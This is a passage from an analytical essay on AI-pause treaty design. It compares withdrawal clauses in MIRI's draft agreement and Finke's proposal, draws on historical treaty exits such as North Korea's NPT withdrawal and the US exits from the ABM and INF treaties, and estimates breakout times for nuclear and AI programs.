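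Scher and colleagues describe several ways to make leaving harder, none of them part of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently shut the clusters down. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep running. Members could also place key AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

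Article XV's weakest point is that it relies on the departing government to ship chips out or admit inspectors. Hosting the data centers in third countries would remove that reliance. But every member would then depend on foreign hosts for its daily AI services, and a host might act under pressure from one side. The great powers, whose data centers matter most, would probably resist the arrangement most. Scher and colleagues call their own choice a minimal form of deterrence.

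### How a four-month notice period follows from construction times

Finke's notice period is a third as long because he imagines a different emergency. In his scenario, a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data center for them. Once the data center is running, that state will be roughly level with the leading members, so they need to be free of the limit by then to stay ahead.

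He then considers how quickly such a center could be built. He assumes that the limit corresponds to what one American data center contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data center (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor) is 12 months. The fastest completed construction of any frontier data center took around four months. He recommends four months' notice, based on the shorter figure.

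A member can leave by the time an outsider's center opens only if D + N ≤ B, where D is the delay before the member notices the project and decides to leave, N is the notice period, and B is the outsider's construction time. If B is 12 months, a four-month notice period leaves eight months for noticing and deciding. If B is four months, which is the case the four-month figure is based on, it leaves no time. A government that then needed six weeks to confirm the intelligence and two more to debate it would be free of the agreement about two months after the center opened, so four months' notice is too long in that case.

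The two construction times also describe different facilities, since the 12 months is a plan for a gigawatt site and the four months is a record for a frontier facility of unspecified size. If exceeding the limit requires a gigawatt, 12 months is the better estimate and members could accept a much longer notice period. If the limit is low, construction time hardly matters, because an outsider could exceed the limit in an existing building. MIRI's ban begins at 10^24 operations, which 1,000 H100s running at half their rated 990 trillion operations per second would reach in a little over three weeks. Finke warns that construction could become faster if the agreement's limit allowed smaller centers, and his four-month estimate would not suit a limit as low as MIRI's.

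He also assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth. If members tracked chip sales, they would see the hardware accumulating before construction began, and the warning would lengthen B. MIRI's drafts would deny chips to outsiders altogether, so this emergency should rarely arise under them.

The most serious limitation is that four months is an estimate of how long a member can safely wait when an outsider threatens it. A government could also announce its withdrawal because it wants to race, and cite some extraordinary event as the reason. The other members would then need an estimate of how long they would take to respond, which does not depend on the speed of construction in a third country.

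#### Dropping the right to withdraw

Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputed withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. The naval treaty is a poor precedent for omitting the clause, since it barred withdrawal only for a fixed period.

His proposal is close to a lock-in. The agreement ends after five years, during which a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they can extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A member without an exit right would wait five years at most unless it consented to an extension. The lack of an exit right is much easier to accept here than in MIRI's agreement, which could last for decades. But Finke notes, in discussing fixed terms, that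 developers who expect no renewal can use the last years to prepare for a rapid restart.

Cheating by another member could justify leaving, as could danger from outsiders. Without a withdrawal clause, a member that discovered cheating would have to prove a material breach under the Vienna Convention before it could lawfully suspend its own obligations.

### One state under both sets of terms

The state in the earlier example again has its chips and staff ready and needs four months for a forbidden training run, but now its chips are in monitored data centers.

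Under Finke's terms, a withdrawing government gives notice and keeps to the training limit for four months. During that time it can still hire, buy more chips and prepare data. It starts its training run at the end of month 4 and finishes at the end of month 8. Its partners know about the withdrawal from the first day, and can try to persuade it to stay or give notice themselves. Those that give notice immediately can start training at the same time, while a partner that hesitates for six weeks starts six weeks late. The clause would therefore protect governments that decide quickly and push all of them toward leaving together.

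Under MIRI's terms, a state's withdrawal announcement also starts the removal of its chips. If the state cooperates, it leaves after twelve months with no cluster above the threshold, and no member may sell it replacements without special authorization. Scher and colleagues suggest that if countries decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a state might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. A single departing state might rebuild faster by smuggling chips or buying them from other non-members, but the four-month run is no longer possible.

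The state could also stop cooperating. If it expels the inspectors at the end of month 3 and starts training at once, it finishes at the end of month 7, a month earlier than under Finke's lawful route. Twelve months' notice cannot prevent this while the chips are still in the country. However, the others would have been on alert for three months, would know from the expulsion what the state intended, and would still have four months to act.

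Article XV sets no timetable for removing chips within the year, so a state could admit inspectors, discuss shipping arrangements and still keep nearly all its clusters until month 11. Fixed stages, such as a quarter of the chips every three months, would cut its capacity earlier and reveal bad faith long before the exit date.

A longer notice period protects the states that stay at the expense of the state that leaves. Finke puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If China were outside an agreement and kept working while the United States stood still, a twelve-month notice period would let China catch up five months before the United States could resume. If the United States left in order to race, the same twelve months would give the other states valuable time. Negotiators must set the notice period before they know which case will occur. MIRI's drafters can accept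 the long period because they expect the coalition to stop the outsider by other means. Finke assumes no such power and expects governments to comply mainly to protect their reputations, so he cannot ask them to wait as long.

### Whether this is still a right to leave

Article XV of MIRI's drafts would leave a withdrawing state with less freedom than it had before it joined, whereas withdrawal from a treaty normally restores that freedom. The state would lose chips that it may have bought before the agreement existed and factory equipment that it may have built itself. Even the proposed reforms of the NPT would take less from a withdrawing state. It also could not run existing AI models on any scale, though a member in good standing could keep running them in its monitored data centers.

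The supreme-interests wording fits badly with the requirement to disarm in order to leave lawfully. A government might invoke it because a rival was secretly building superintelligence, but would then have to disarm in the face of that threat. It would have better options as a member, because it could take Protective Actions against the rival and the other parties would have promised not to retaliate. A state that understood the terms would have few honest reasons to use the clause.

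One defense of the clause is that a state that left would no longer have to admit inspectors to its research organizations, pay for the agreement's institutions or follow rules that the council rewrites. A country with little AI industry would lose little by giving up its few clusters to leave, but the United States or China would lose the core of its AI industry.

MIRI restricts withdrawal intentionally. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal", since one state's departure could lead others to follow it into a race. The parties would regard a state that leaves as having given up its right to AI infrastructure, and that state would have to negotiate separately to avoid Protective Actions. On this view, no state, inside or outside the agreement, may create superintelligence or weaken the world's ability to prevent it. A state may therefore leave the organization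 and its procedures, but not the ban. That position is coherent if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as MIRI believes. A government that thinks the danger is much lower would be accepting a permanent restriction under a clause that appears to protect its sovereignty.

Such a government might refuse to join. One of the November draft's authors replied to this worry in an online discussion, arguing that neither refusing nor withdrawing should look attractive, because members would have chips to run existing models, while outsiders would have no chips or would risk disruption by the coalition. The same author expected negotiators to rework the withdrawal terms heavily and expressed little confidence in them, citing a lack of expertise. The September draft similarly warns that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

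The argument depends on the coalition being willing to impose the costs and on the withdrawing state minding them enough. Scher and colleagues concede that this is difficult in practice. North Korea left the NPT and continued its weapons program despite Security Council sanctions.

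## The record of states that left or gave up weapons capacity

Governments leave treaties regularly, but most treaties never lose a member. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, in the records of the United Nations and other treaty offices. From 1975 onward, a state left such a treaty about once every ten days. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member. Older treaties had lost members more often, which suggests that states often leave because the rules are out of date.

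### Exit clauses and the cost of using them

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied the clauses that let states leave treaties, using a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty series, most of them between two states. Sixty percent had an exit clause, as Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, but more than half of the security agreements had none. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months. Finke compared his four-month notice period with 86 agreements, presumably the ones with an exit clause, since sixty percent of 142 is about 85.

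Koremenos and Nau also found longer notice periods in treaties that address an enforcement problem, where each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply. An agreement to stop an AI race would have a severe enforcement problem, so negotiators' usual practice suggests a longer notice period than the NPT's three months. In a later sample, Koremenos (2016, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*) found withdrawal provisions in 70 percent of agreements. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had no withdrawal provision, no escape clause (which lets a state suspend its obligations temporarily) and no end date.

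Leaving a treaty measurably damages a state's diplomatic relations. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt identified 572 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state left a multilateral treaty while others stayed bound. He concentrated on the 222 cases in which the state left first, because one departure makes others more likely. He then compared how often fellow members and outsiders ratified new agreements with that state before and after it left. Over the next seven years, fellow members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it, while outsiders showed no similar change. After exits from security and economic treaties, the decline extended to agreements on other subjects. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI would probably accept a decline of this size, but the figure is an average over many treaties with much lower stakes.

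These data cannot show how often states would leave a treaty on a decisive technology. A fisheries agreement counts the same as the NPT, and a low exit rate could mean that leaving harms the state that leaves or that most treaties require little of their members. Helfer also left out treaties between two states, such as the ABM Treaty, and withdrawal notices that states retracted before they took effect, which probably include North Korea's first attempt to leave the NPT.

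A count of withdrawals also misses governments that stay and cheat. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program while it was a party. Finke cites Boris Yeltsin's later admission of this.

### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. By then it had a small reactor at Yongbyon, running since 1986, and a plant that could separate plutonium from the used fuel. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, citing a US–South Korean military exercise and the agency's alleged bias.

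In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. On 11 June, after talks with the United States and one day before the notice period ended, North Korea suspended its withdrawal. Under a 1994 agreement with Washington, it froze the reactor and the separation plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. It had obtained these concessions by threatening to leave. About 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough material for several bombs, stayed in the country under IAEA seal.

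The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea removed the seals and cameras in December and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

Many governments rejected this argument. They held that a state that calls off its withdrawal must give a new three months' notice if it later decides to leave. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that a withdrawal that does not meet the treaty's conditions has no effect, and the state remains a party that may be in breach. But a new notice period would have ended in April 2003, so this objection alone could have delayed the exit by only three months. The NPT's members never agreed on North Korea's status.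 At their meetings, the chair avoided the question by keeping the country's nameplate in custody.

North Korea had most of what it needed to build nuclear weapons when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It restarted its reactor in February 2003 and claimed to have finished separating the plutonium from its stored fuel rods by the end of June. American visitors found the storage pond empty in January 2004. Outside experts estimated that the rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for roughly four to six bombs. North Korea declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons and carried out its first test on 9 October 2006.

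The best time to respond was the first half of 2003, before North Korea had extracted all the plutonium from its stored fuel rods. The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council in February. In April the Council expressed concern but did not condemn the withdrawal, and China opposed stronger action. The United States was at war in Iraq, and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The Council imposed its first sanctions in 2006, after North Korea had tested missiles and then a bomb. The other states had ten years' warning that North Korea might leave, but it did little good because they could not agree on a response they were willing to carry out.

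### The American withdrawals from missile treaties

The United States left two arms control treaties under much easier conditions. The ABM Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither superpower would strike first if it could not block the retaliation. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from developing defenses against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The exit took effect on 13 June 2002.

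The Pentagon had already been testing interceptors for years, and on 15 June it began work on missile silos in Alaska that the treaty would have forbidden. Crews placed the first interceptor in a silo in July 2004.

Russia had few ways to punish the United States for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but denied that it threatened Russia's security, and in May 2002 he signed a new treaty with Bush to reduce nuclear warheads. The day after the American exit, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force. This immediate reaction was mild, but in 2018 Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defenses.

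The INF Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States had publicly accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles. On 1 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and announced that it would suspend its obligations the next day, citing Russia's breach. The NATO allies supported the American decision, and Russia suspended its obligations too.

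The suspension made the notice period much less important. The treaty had always allowed research, which the United States had begun in 2017, but it prohibited production and flight tests. Once the United States suspended its obligations, the Pentagon could start making missile parts six months before the legal exit. The Pentagon launched a modified naval cruise missile from the ground on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended. In an AI agreement, a member that accused another of cheating could also suspend its obligations to avoid the notice period, and the accusation would be the accused state's only warning.

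### The landmine convention

Five European countries left the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. The convention requires six months' notice and "a full explanation of the reasons", as Helfer noted in 2005. All five cited the threat from Russia, which has never joined the convention. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

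These governments had very few mines ready. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million under the convention, so they had to buy or manufacture new ones. But landmines are simple devices, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland soon announced plans to produce them. The UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and other members of the convention criticized the withdrawals, but the five countries faced no sanctions.

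Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the convention binds a departing state until the end of any armed conflict it is fighting. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation, and several other members objected that the convention does not allow this. The wartime rule therefore did not secure Ukraine's compliance.

The five states withdrew in circumstances that resembled the emergency for which Finke designed his exit clause, a growing threat from a state outside the agreement. However, they had allies to protect them while they rebuilt their stocks, and mines would strengthen their borders without giving any of them a lasting advantage over the other members.

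### Iran's threats to leave the NPT

Iran has threatened for years to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but has not given notice. In January 2020 its foreign minister said that it would leave if European governments took its nuclear file to the Security Council. Iran remained a party after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and after Britain, France and Germany brought about the return of UN sanctions that September.

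The threats became more concrete during the second round of attacks. On 28 March 2026 a lawmaker announced a fast-tracked bill to leave the NPT, but parliament had not met since the strikes began, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). The bill would also repeal the law that put the 2015 nuclear deal into effect and support a new arrangement for peaceful nuclear work with friendly countries. Its sponsor quoted the supreme-interests clause, according to Tehran Times's *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. A parliamentary spokesman complained that membership had not protected Iran's nuclear sites from repeated attack, but said Iran still did not seek nuclear weapons.

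In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in two decades, by a vote of 23 to 3 with Russia, China and Niger opposed. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* reports that lawmakers then sent parliament's presiding board a bill to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and that the speaker had to approve the bill before debate could begin. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council called withdrawal a possible response to American and Israeli threats, but repeated that Iran would not build weapons.

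The campaign continued in November, when lawmakers debated leaving the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Two days later, a senior member of parliament described withdrawal as a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). On 23 November, Ebrahim Azizi, the head of parliament's national security committee, said that members were ready to pass the necessary law urgently, but stressed that the country's leadership had to decide first (Vesti.bg, *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО*, 2026, citing Russian and Iranian news agencies). Parliament has prepared the legal means of leaving, but the bills are weak evidence that the leadership intends to use them.

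Iran's present capacity is hard to judge. Before the June 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants, and the agency has since lost track of the material. The IAEA board's referral cited missing information about the uranium stock and lack of access to important sites, according to Pogled.info's *Техеран подготвя правен механизъм за излизане от ядрения договор* (2026).

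Iran may therefore have little to gain from a formal exit. It already keeps inspectors away from much of what they want to see, and a three-month notice period would give its enemies a reason to attack and time to prepare. It could also lose support from Russia and China by leaving. Threatening to leave may still help it in negotiations, as it helped North Korea in 1993. Helfer describes the same tactic in less dangerous settings, such as the American withdrawals from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, both of which the United States later rejoined.

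### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them all up. By 1989 it had six finished bombs and parts of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled as the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. The bombs had lost much of their military purpose, and they made it harder to end the country's isolation. Critics suspect that the white government also did not want a future Black-majority government to inherit them.

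South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before it joined the NPT in July 1991, but President de Klerk did not reveal that they had existed until March 1993. IAEA inspectors had to reconstruct the enrichment plant's output from old operating records to check that no uranium was missing. They found no sign that South Africa had hidden any, but verification depended heavily on the cooperation of a government that wanted to convince them. South Africa also kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs under safeguards, which left it with some of the means to make new ones. Outside estimates put the stock at roughly 200 kilograms, and South Africa later resisted American requests to give it up.

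Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, as well as smaller battlefield weapons that went to Russia by May 1992. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the NPT on the same day and transferred its last warheads to Russia by June 1996. It also received reactor fuel, debt relief and American money for dismantling missiles in return. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine, and Russia broke it by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022.

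Whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent is still disputed. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Russian plants maintained the warheads. Most of the missiles were built to reach the United States and were poorly suited to nearby Russian targets. Ukraine also lacked plants to produce weapons material. Some therefore argue that Ukraine had physical custody of weapons it could not fire and would soon have been unable to maintain.

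Those who think Ukraine could have gained control of the arsenal point to its industry. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built some of the missiles, and engineers in Kharkiv had designed guidance systems. Ukraine also had bombers with nuclear cruise missiles. With physical access to the warheads, its engineers might have bypassed the locks or reused the nuclear material, and some Western analysts expected this to take only a year or two. But Russia could have attacked during that time, and the United States was pressing Ukraine to disarm. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons to deter Russia. He was right about Russian aggression, but Ukraine might still have been unable to gain control of the arsenal before Russia stopped it.

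An AI lab agreement could produce a similar dispute. If one country hosted the lab's chips and other members held the keys needed to run them, the host would possess the chips but not immediately control them. The other members would need to know how long the host's engineers would take to bypass the locks.

### How much the leavers had ready

The three completed withdrawals from nuclear and missile treaties each had an early result within months or days, but the later steps took years.

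| Withdrawal | Early step and time after exit | Later step and time after exit |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea from the NPT, January 2003 | Finished separating plutonium from stored fuel, by its own account: about 6 months | First nuclear test: 45 months |
| United States from the ABM Treaty, June 2002 | Began building interceptor silos: 2 days | First interceptor in a silo: 25 months |
| United States from the INF Treaty, August 2019 | First flight test: 16 days | First deployment abroad, in the Philippines: 56 months |

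Both countries already had some capacity when they left. The United States had done the research that the treaties permitted, and North Korea had kept its fuel and its separation plant through an eight-year freeze. These cases support the view that a state's capacity on the day it leaves largely determines how soon it can act. The long delays before the later steps provide little reassurance about an AI agreement, because a government could use a newly trained model without building silos or shipping launchers.

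The record contains no close precedent for a monopoly design that really dismantled national programs. The countries that left the landmine treaty had destroyed their stocks under it before leaving to rebuild them, but mines are cheap and easy to make. No state has given up a weapon that is hard to build, left the treaty that forbade it and then built it again. South Africa might have been able to, but it never tried. The expectation that a state leaving such a design would rebuild slowly therefore has to come from estimates of the technical work.

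The cases also do not show that weapons capacity makes a state leave. Japan has separated plutonium and both enrichment and reprocessing technology, and Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil can enrich uranium. All four have stayed in the NPT. Even if states with capacity left more often, capacity might not be the cause, because a government that already intends to leave may build it first. Only one state has announced a withdrawal from the NPT in more than half a century, which is too few to separate these explanations statistically.

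Ukraine's case shows that written assurances can fail a state that disarms, but it does not show how often they fail. Like Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up Soviet warheads in the 1990s and received similar promises, and Russia has not invaded either of them.

The mild responses to past withdrawals may also be misleading. A government is more likely to leave when it expects the others to do little, as the United States could in 2001, so the record of withdrawals overrepresents weak responses. It also omits governments that stayed because they feared a severe response, and Iran may be one of them.

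## Estimates of breakout time

There is no past case to go by, so estimates of how long a disarmed state would need to rebuild start from the technical steps. The best-known estimate shaped the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other governments, including the United States. American negotiators had instructions to extend Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They measured breakout time up to the point when Iran would have enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

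### How the Iran deal arrived at one year

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 percent and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share in stages. JINSA (2022), a US advocacy group critical of the deal, lists four quantities that set the breakout time: the size of the enriched stockpile, its enrichment level, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges. In simplified form:

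T = W / (n × e)

T is the breakout time in years, W is the enrichment work still needed for one bomb, n is the number of centrifuges, and e is the work one centrifuge does in a year. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. A larger or more highly enriched stockpile lowers W, because the state has already done part of the work.

The deal capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent. It also let Iran keep 6,104 centrifuges of its oldest type and use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. A state with that stockpile and plenty of natural uranium needs about 3,900 units of enrichment work to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, by the standard enrichment formula. If each centrifuge does 0.8 units a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,050 and would finish in eleven to twelve months.

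The result depends heavily on centrifuge efficiency. In 2014 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization gave figures that imply about 1.3 units per machine. On that basis the Washington Institute, a US think tank, calculated that Iran might need only seven or eight months.

Analysts also disagreed about which machines to count. Iran had dismantled and stored about 1,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. American officials assumed that Iran would not reinstall them during a breakout and estimated a breakout time of twelve months. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* assumed that Iran would reinstall them and estimated eight months. After 2018 Iran did put stored machines back into service fairly quickly, which supports the lower estimate. An AI agreement that let members store their chips at home would raise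 the same question of whether to count stored hardware.

The one-year figure excluded the work of turning the uranium into a weapon, such as casting the metal and making the explosives around it. A small team can do much of this in ordinary workshops, so outsiders may not see it and cannot reliably estimate how long it will take. Enrichment at declared sites, however, happens in large plants that inspectors visit. Once a state has weapons-grade uranium, it can move the material elsewhere, so breakout time ends at the last stage when other governments could expect to see the effort and stop it. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US officer, told Congress that Iran would need less than two weeks to produce the material and several more months to build a weapon.

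Iran's breakout time was a matter of weeks when the nuclear negotiations began. Under a 2013 interim agreement, Iran lengthened it by stopping enrichment to 20 percent and diluting or converting the material it had already enriched to that level, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* estimates that the final deal then raised it from two or three months to more than a year.

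The one-year breakout time would have shrunk even if everyone had complied, because the deal let Iran expand its centrifuge program later. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) calculated that breakout time would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard (2020) estimated that breakout time was 3.8 months by late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months. In May 2024, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) estimated that Iran could break out in about one week and have enough material for almost eight weapons within a month. Attacks on Iran's plants since then have made that estimate obsolete.

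Returning to the old limits would probably not have restored Iran's old breakout time. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Recent Irreversible Nuclear Advances* argues that Iran had made gains with advanced centrifuges that no renewed deal could undo. Similarly, an AI agreement could not undo what engineers had learned.

### The steps of an AI breakout

An AI agreement would need a different end point, and no candidate is as clear as the 25 kilograms of uranium used in nuclear estimates. Breakout could end with the first training run above the legal limit, a model as good as the joint lab's, a system that automates AI research, or superintelligence. A state might reach the first of these in months and the last only after many years, or never. Estimates that use different end points can therefore differ widely without contradicting each other.

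For any of these end points, a state has to regain chips and the power to run them, reassemble its staff, recover or retrain a strong model, and then improve that model until it reaches the end point. The total is roughly:

T = max(H, S) + R + A

H is the time the state needs to regain hardware and power, and S is the time it needs to reassemble staff. It can do both at once, so only the longer of the two counts toward breakout time. It can also buy chips while contractors are still constructing the building. R is the time to retrain a model that matches the one the state gave up. If the state still has the weights, R is close to zero, because copying files takes hours or days. A is the time to advance from that model to the end point.

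Retraining and most of the final advance have to wait for both machines and people. The steps still overlap somewhat, because a few engineers can prepare data and test methods on a small number of chips while the main site is being built. The formula therefore slightly overstates the total time.

The calculation for the final step resembles the one for Iran. The number of chips corresponds to the number of centrifuges (n), the efficiency of the training methods to the efficiency of the centrifuges (e), and the best model the state has at the start to the stockpile of enriched uranium. Limiting any of the three lengthens the breakout time, so negotiators could let a state keep a better model if it accepts fewer chips.

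### What would shorten the time

Unlike weapons-grade uranium, AI models can help build their successors. They write code, run experiments and suggest improvements, and better models do this faster. An essay published in September 2026, shortly before the Trump-Xi summit, argues that going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous capability would therefore take less time than going from 60 to 80 percent. If so, raising the permitted level from 60 to 80 percent would cut breakout time by more than half.

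Uranium enrichment is more like AI development than the essay suggests when it presents uranium as the simpler, linear case. Enriching natural uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is why the Iran deal kept the permitted level so low. In AI, unlike in enrichment, progress speeds up the work itself, by an amount that nobody can yet calculate.

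Better algorithms weaken any cap on computing power and shorten breakout time. If breakout would take two years when governments sign a cap, it could take much less time five years later, even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. Iran's centrifuges also improved, but new machines took years to develop and had to be built one by one, whereas a better algorithm can spread as soon as someone publishes it.

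Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, limit how far an agreement can set a state back. Even if governments order companies to delete their private weights, they cannot recall the published ones. The September essay puts the best open-weight models six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. A state that lost all its private models would thus restart from where the leaders were less than a year before the agreement.

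Open models also make a strict training cap less effective, because a departing state could begin with a published model that no member would have been allowed to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open models released in 2025, took about four and five times as much computation, respectively, as their proposed ban would allow.

### A target of two to three years

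The September 2026 essay proposes choosing the permitted level of AI by working backward from a breakout time, as the Iran deal did. Under this proposal, the agreement should leave at least two to three years between the best permitted model and either AI that improves itself without human researchers or AI that could help someone carry out a biological attack.

This figure is a goal with a safety margin, not an estimate of how long a breakout would take today. The essay calls for confidence that a breakout would take at least one year, so that slow institutions can react, and assumes that any forecast will have large errors. An error that cut three years to one would still leave some time to react, but the same proportional error would cut one year to four months, which might not be enough.

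The author estimates that full self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace, so a freeze at the present frontier would miss the target. The essay therefore suggests deleting the most capable models, including GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. If that put every developer back to the level of the open models, it would add six to eight months at the current pace, for a total of 18 to 32 months. Limits on chips would have to add the rest of the time needed to meet the target.

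The permitted level could also change. If someone released an open model above the limit, the authority running the pause would reduce how many chips any one organization could hold. The Iran deal followed similar logic, but its inspectors could weigh uranium and count centrifuges. The AI authority would have to estimate how much closer a new algorithm had brought the world to danger, and members would have strong reasons to dispute the estimate.

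### How long the hardware takes

Construction is the step with the best data. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track when construction of the largest American data centers starts, when each site first operates and when its power capacity reaches one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a wider range in Epoch's data, from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

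The shortest planned construction times are less reliable than the general range. Finke cites twelve months for a gigawatt site. This matches the plan for xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the fastest of five such sites expected in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). More than a year after work had begun, Epoch's September 2026 ranking still put the site at about 946 megawatts.

If inspectors removed the chips but left the building, a departing state would only need to refit it. Epoch assumes 150 days between the completion of a roof and first operation. This covers racks, wiring and networks, and Epoch adds time if cooling or power is missing. The figure is a default that Epoch uses where it lacks data, but it suggests that reusing an empty hall could take about five months.

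These figures come from companies with money, willing suppliers and access to the newest chips. A state under sanctions might have none of these and take much longer. But it might not need a gigawatt, because the power required depends on the end point and falls as algorithms improve.

### The secret project in AI 2040

The longest estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and put nearly all advanced chips in data centers that both can audit. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In one branch, China runs a secret project with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, when the world has the equivalent of some 200 million and uses about half of that for AI research.

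The global total is a projection. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the group's earlier scenario, projected a total of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, with that total growing 2.25-fold a year. At that rate it would reach about 225 million by December 2028, so the two forecasts agree, but the same forecasters made both.

The size of the secret project is far less certain. According to a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional Research for Plan A*, the scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power outside the agreement without giving the United States clear evidence (an 80 percent interval). The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for detection. That is 0.75 percent of a total of 200 million, while the project in the branch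 has 0.25 percent, a third as much. *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander's summary of the scenario, uses 1.5 percent and reports that even a project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

One reader calculated that the secret project would reach superintelligence around 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years for work that the leading companies would have finished in about one. A member of the team answered that progress depends largely on compute and that the project would have very little. In another exchange, under *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, the team estimated the project's compute at about a thirtieth of what a leading lab had before the deal. If research speed depended on compute alone, the project would need about thirty years to do one year of the lab's work. The shorter estimate implies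 that the project also benefits from public advances, or that having fewer chips slows research less than proportionally.

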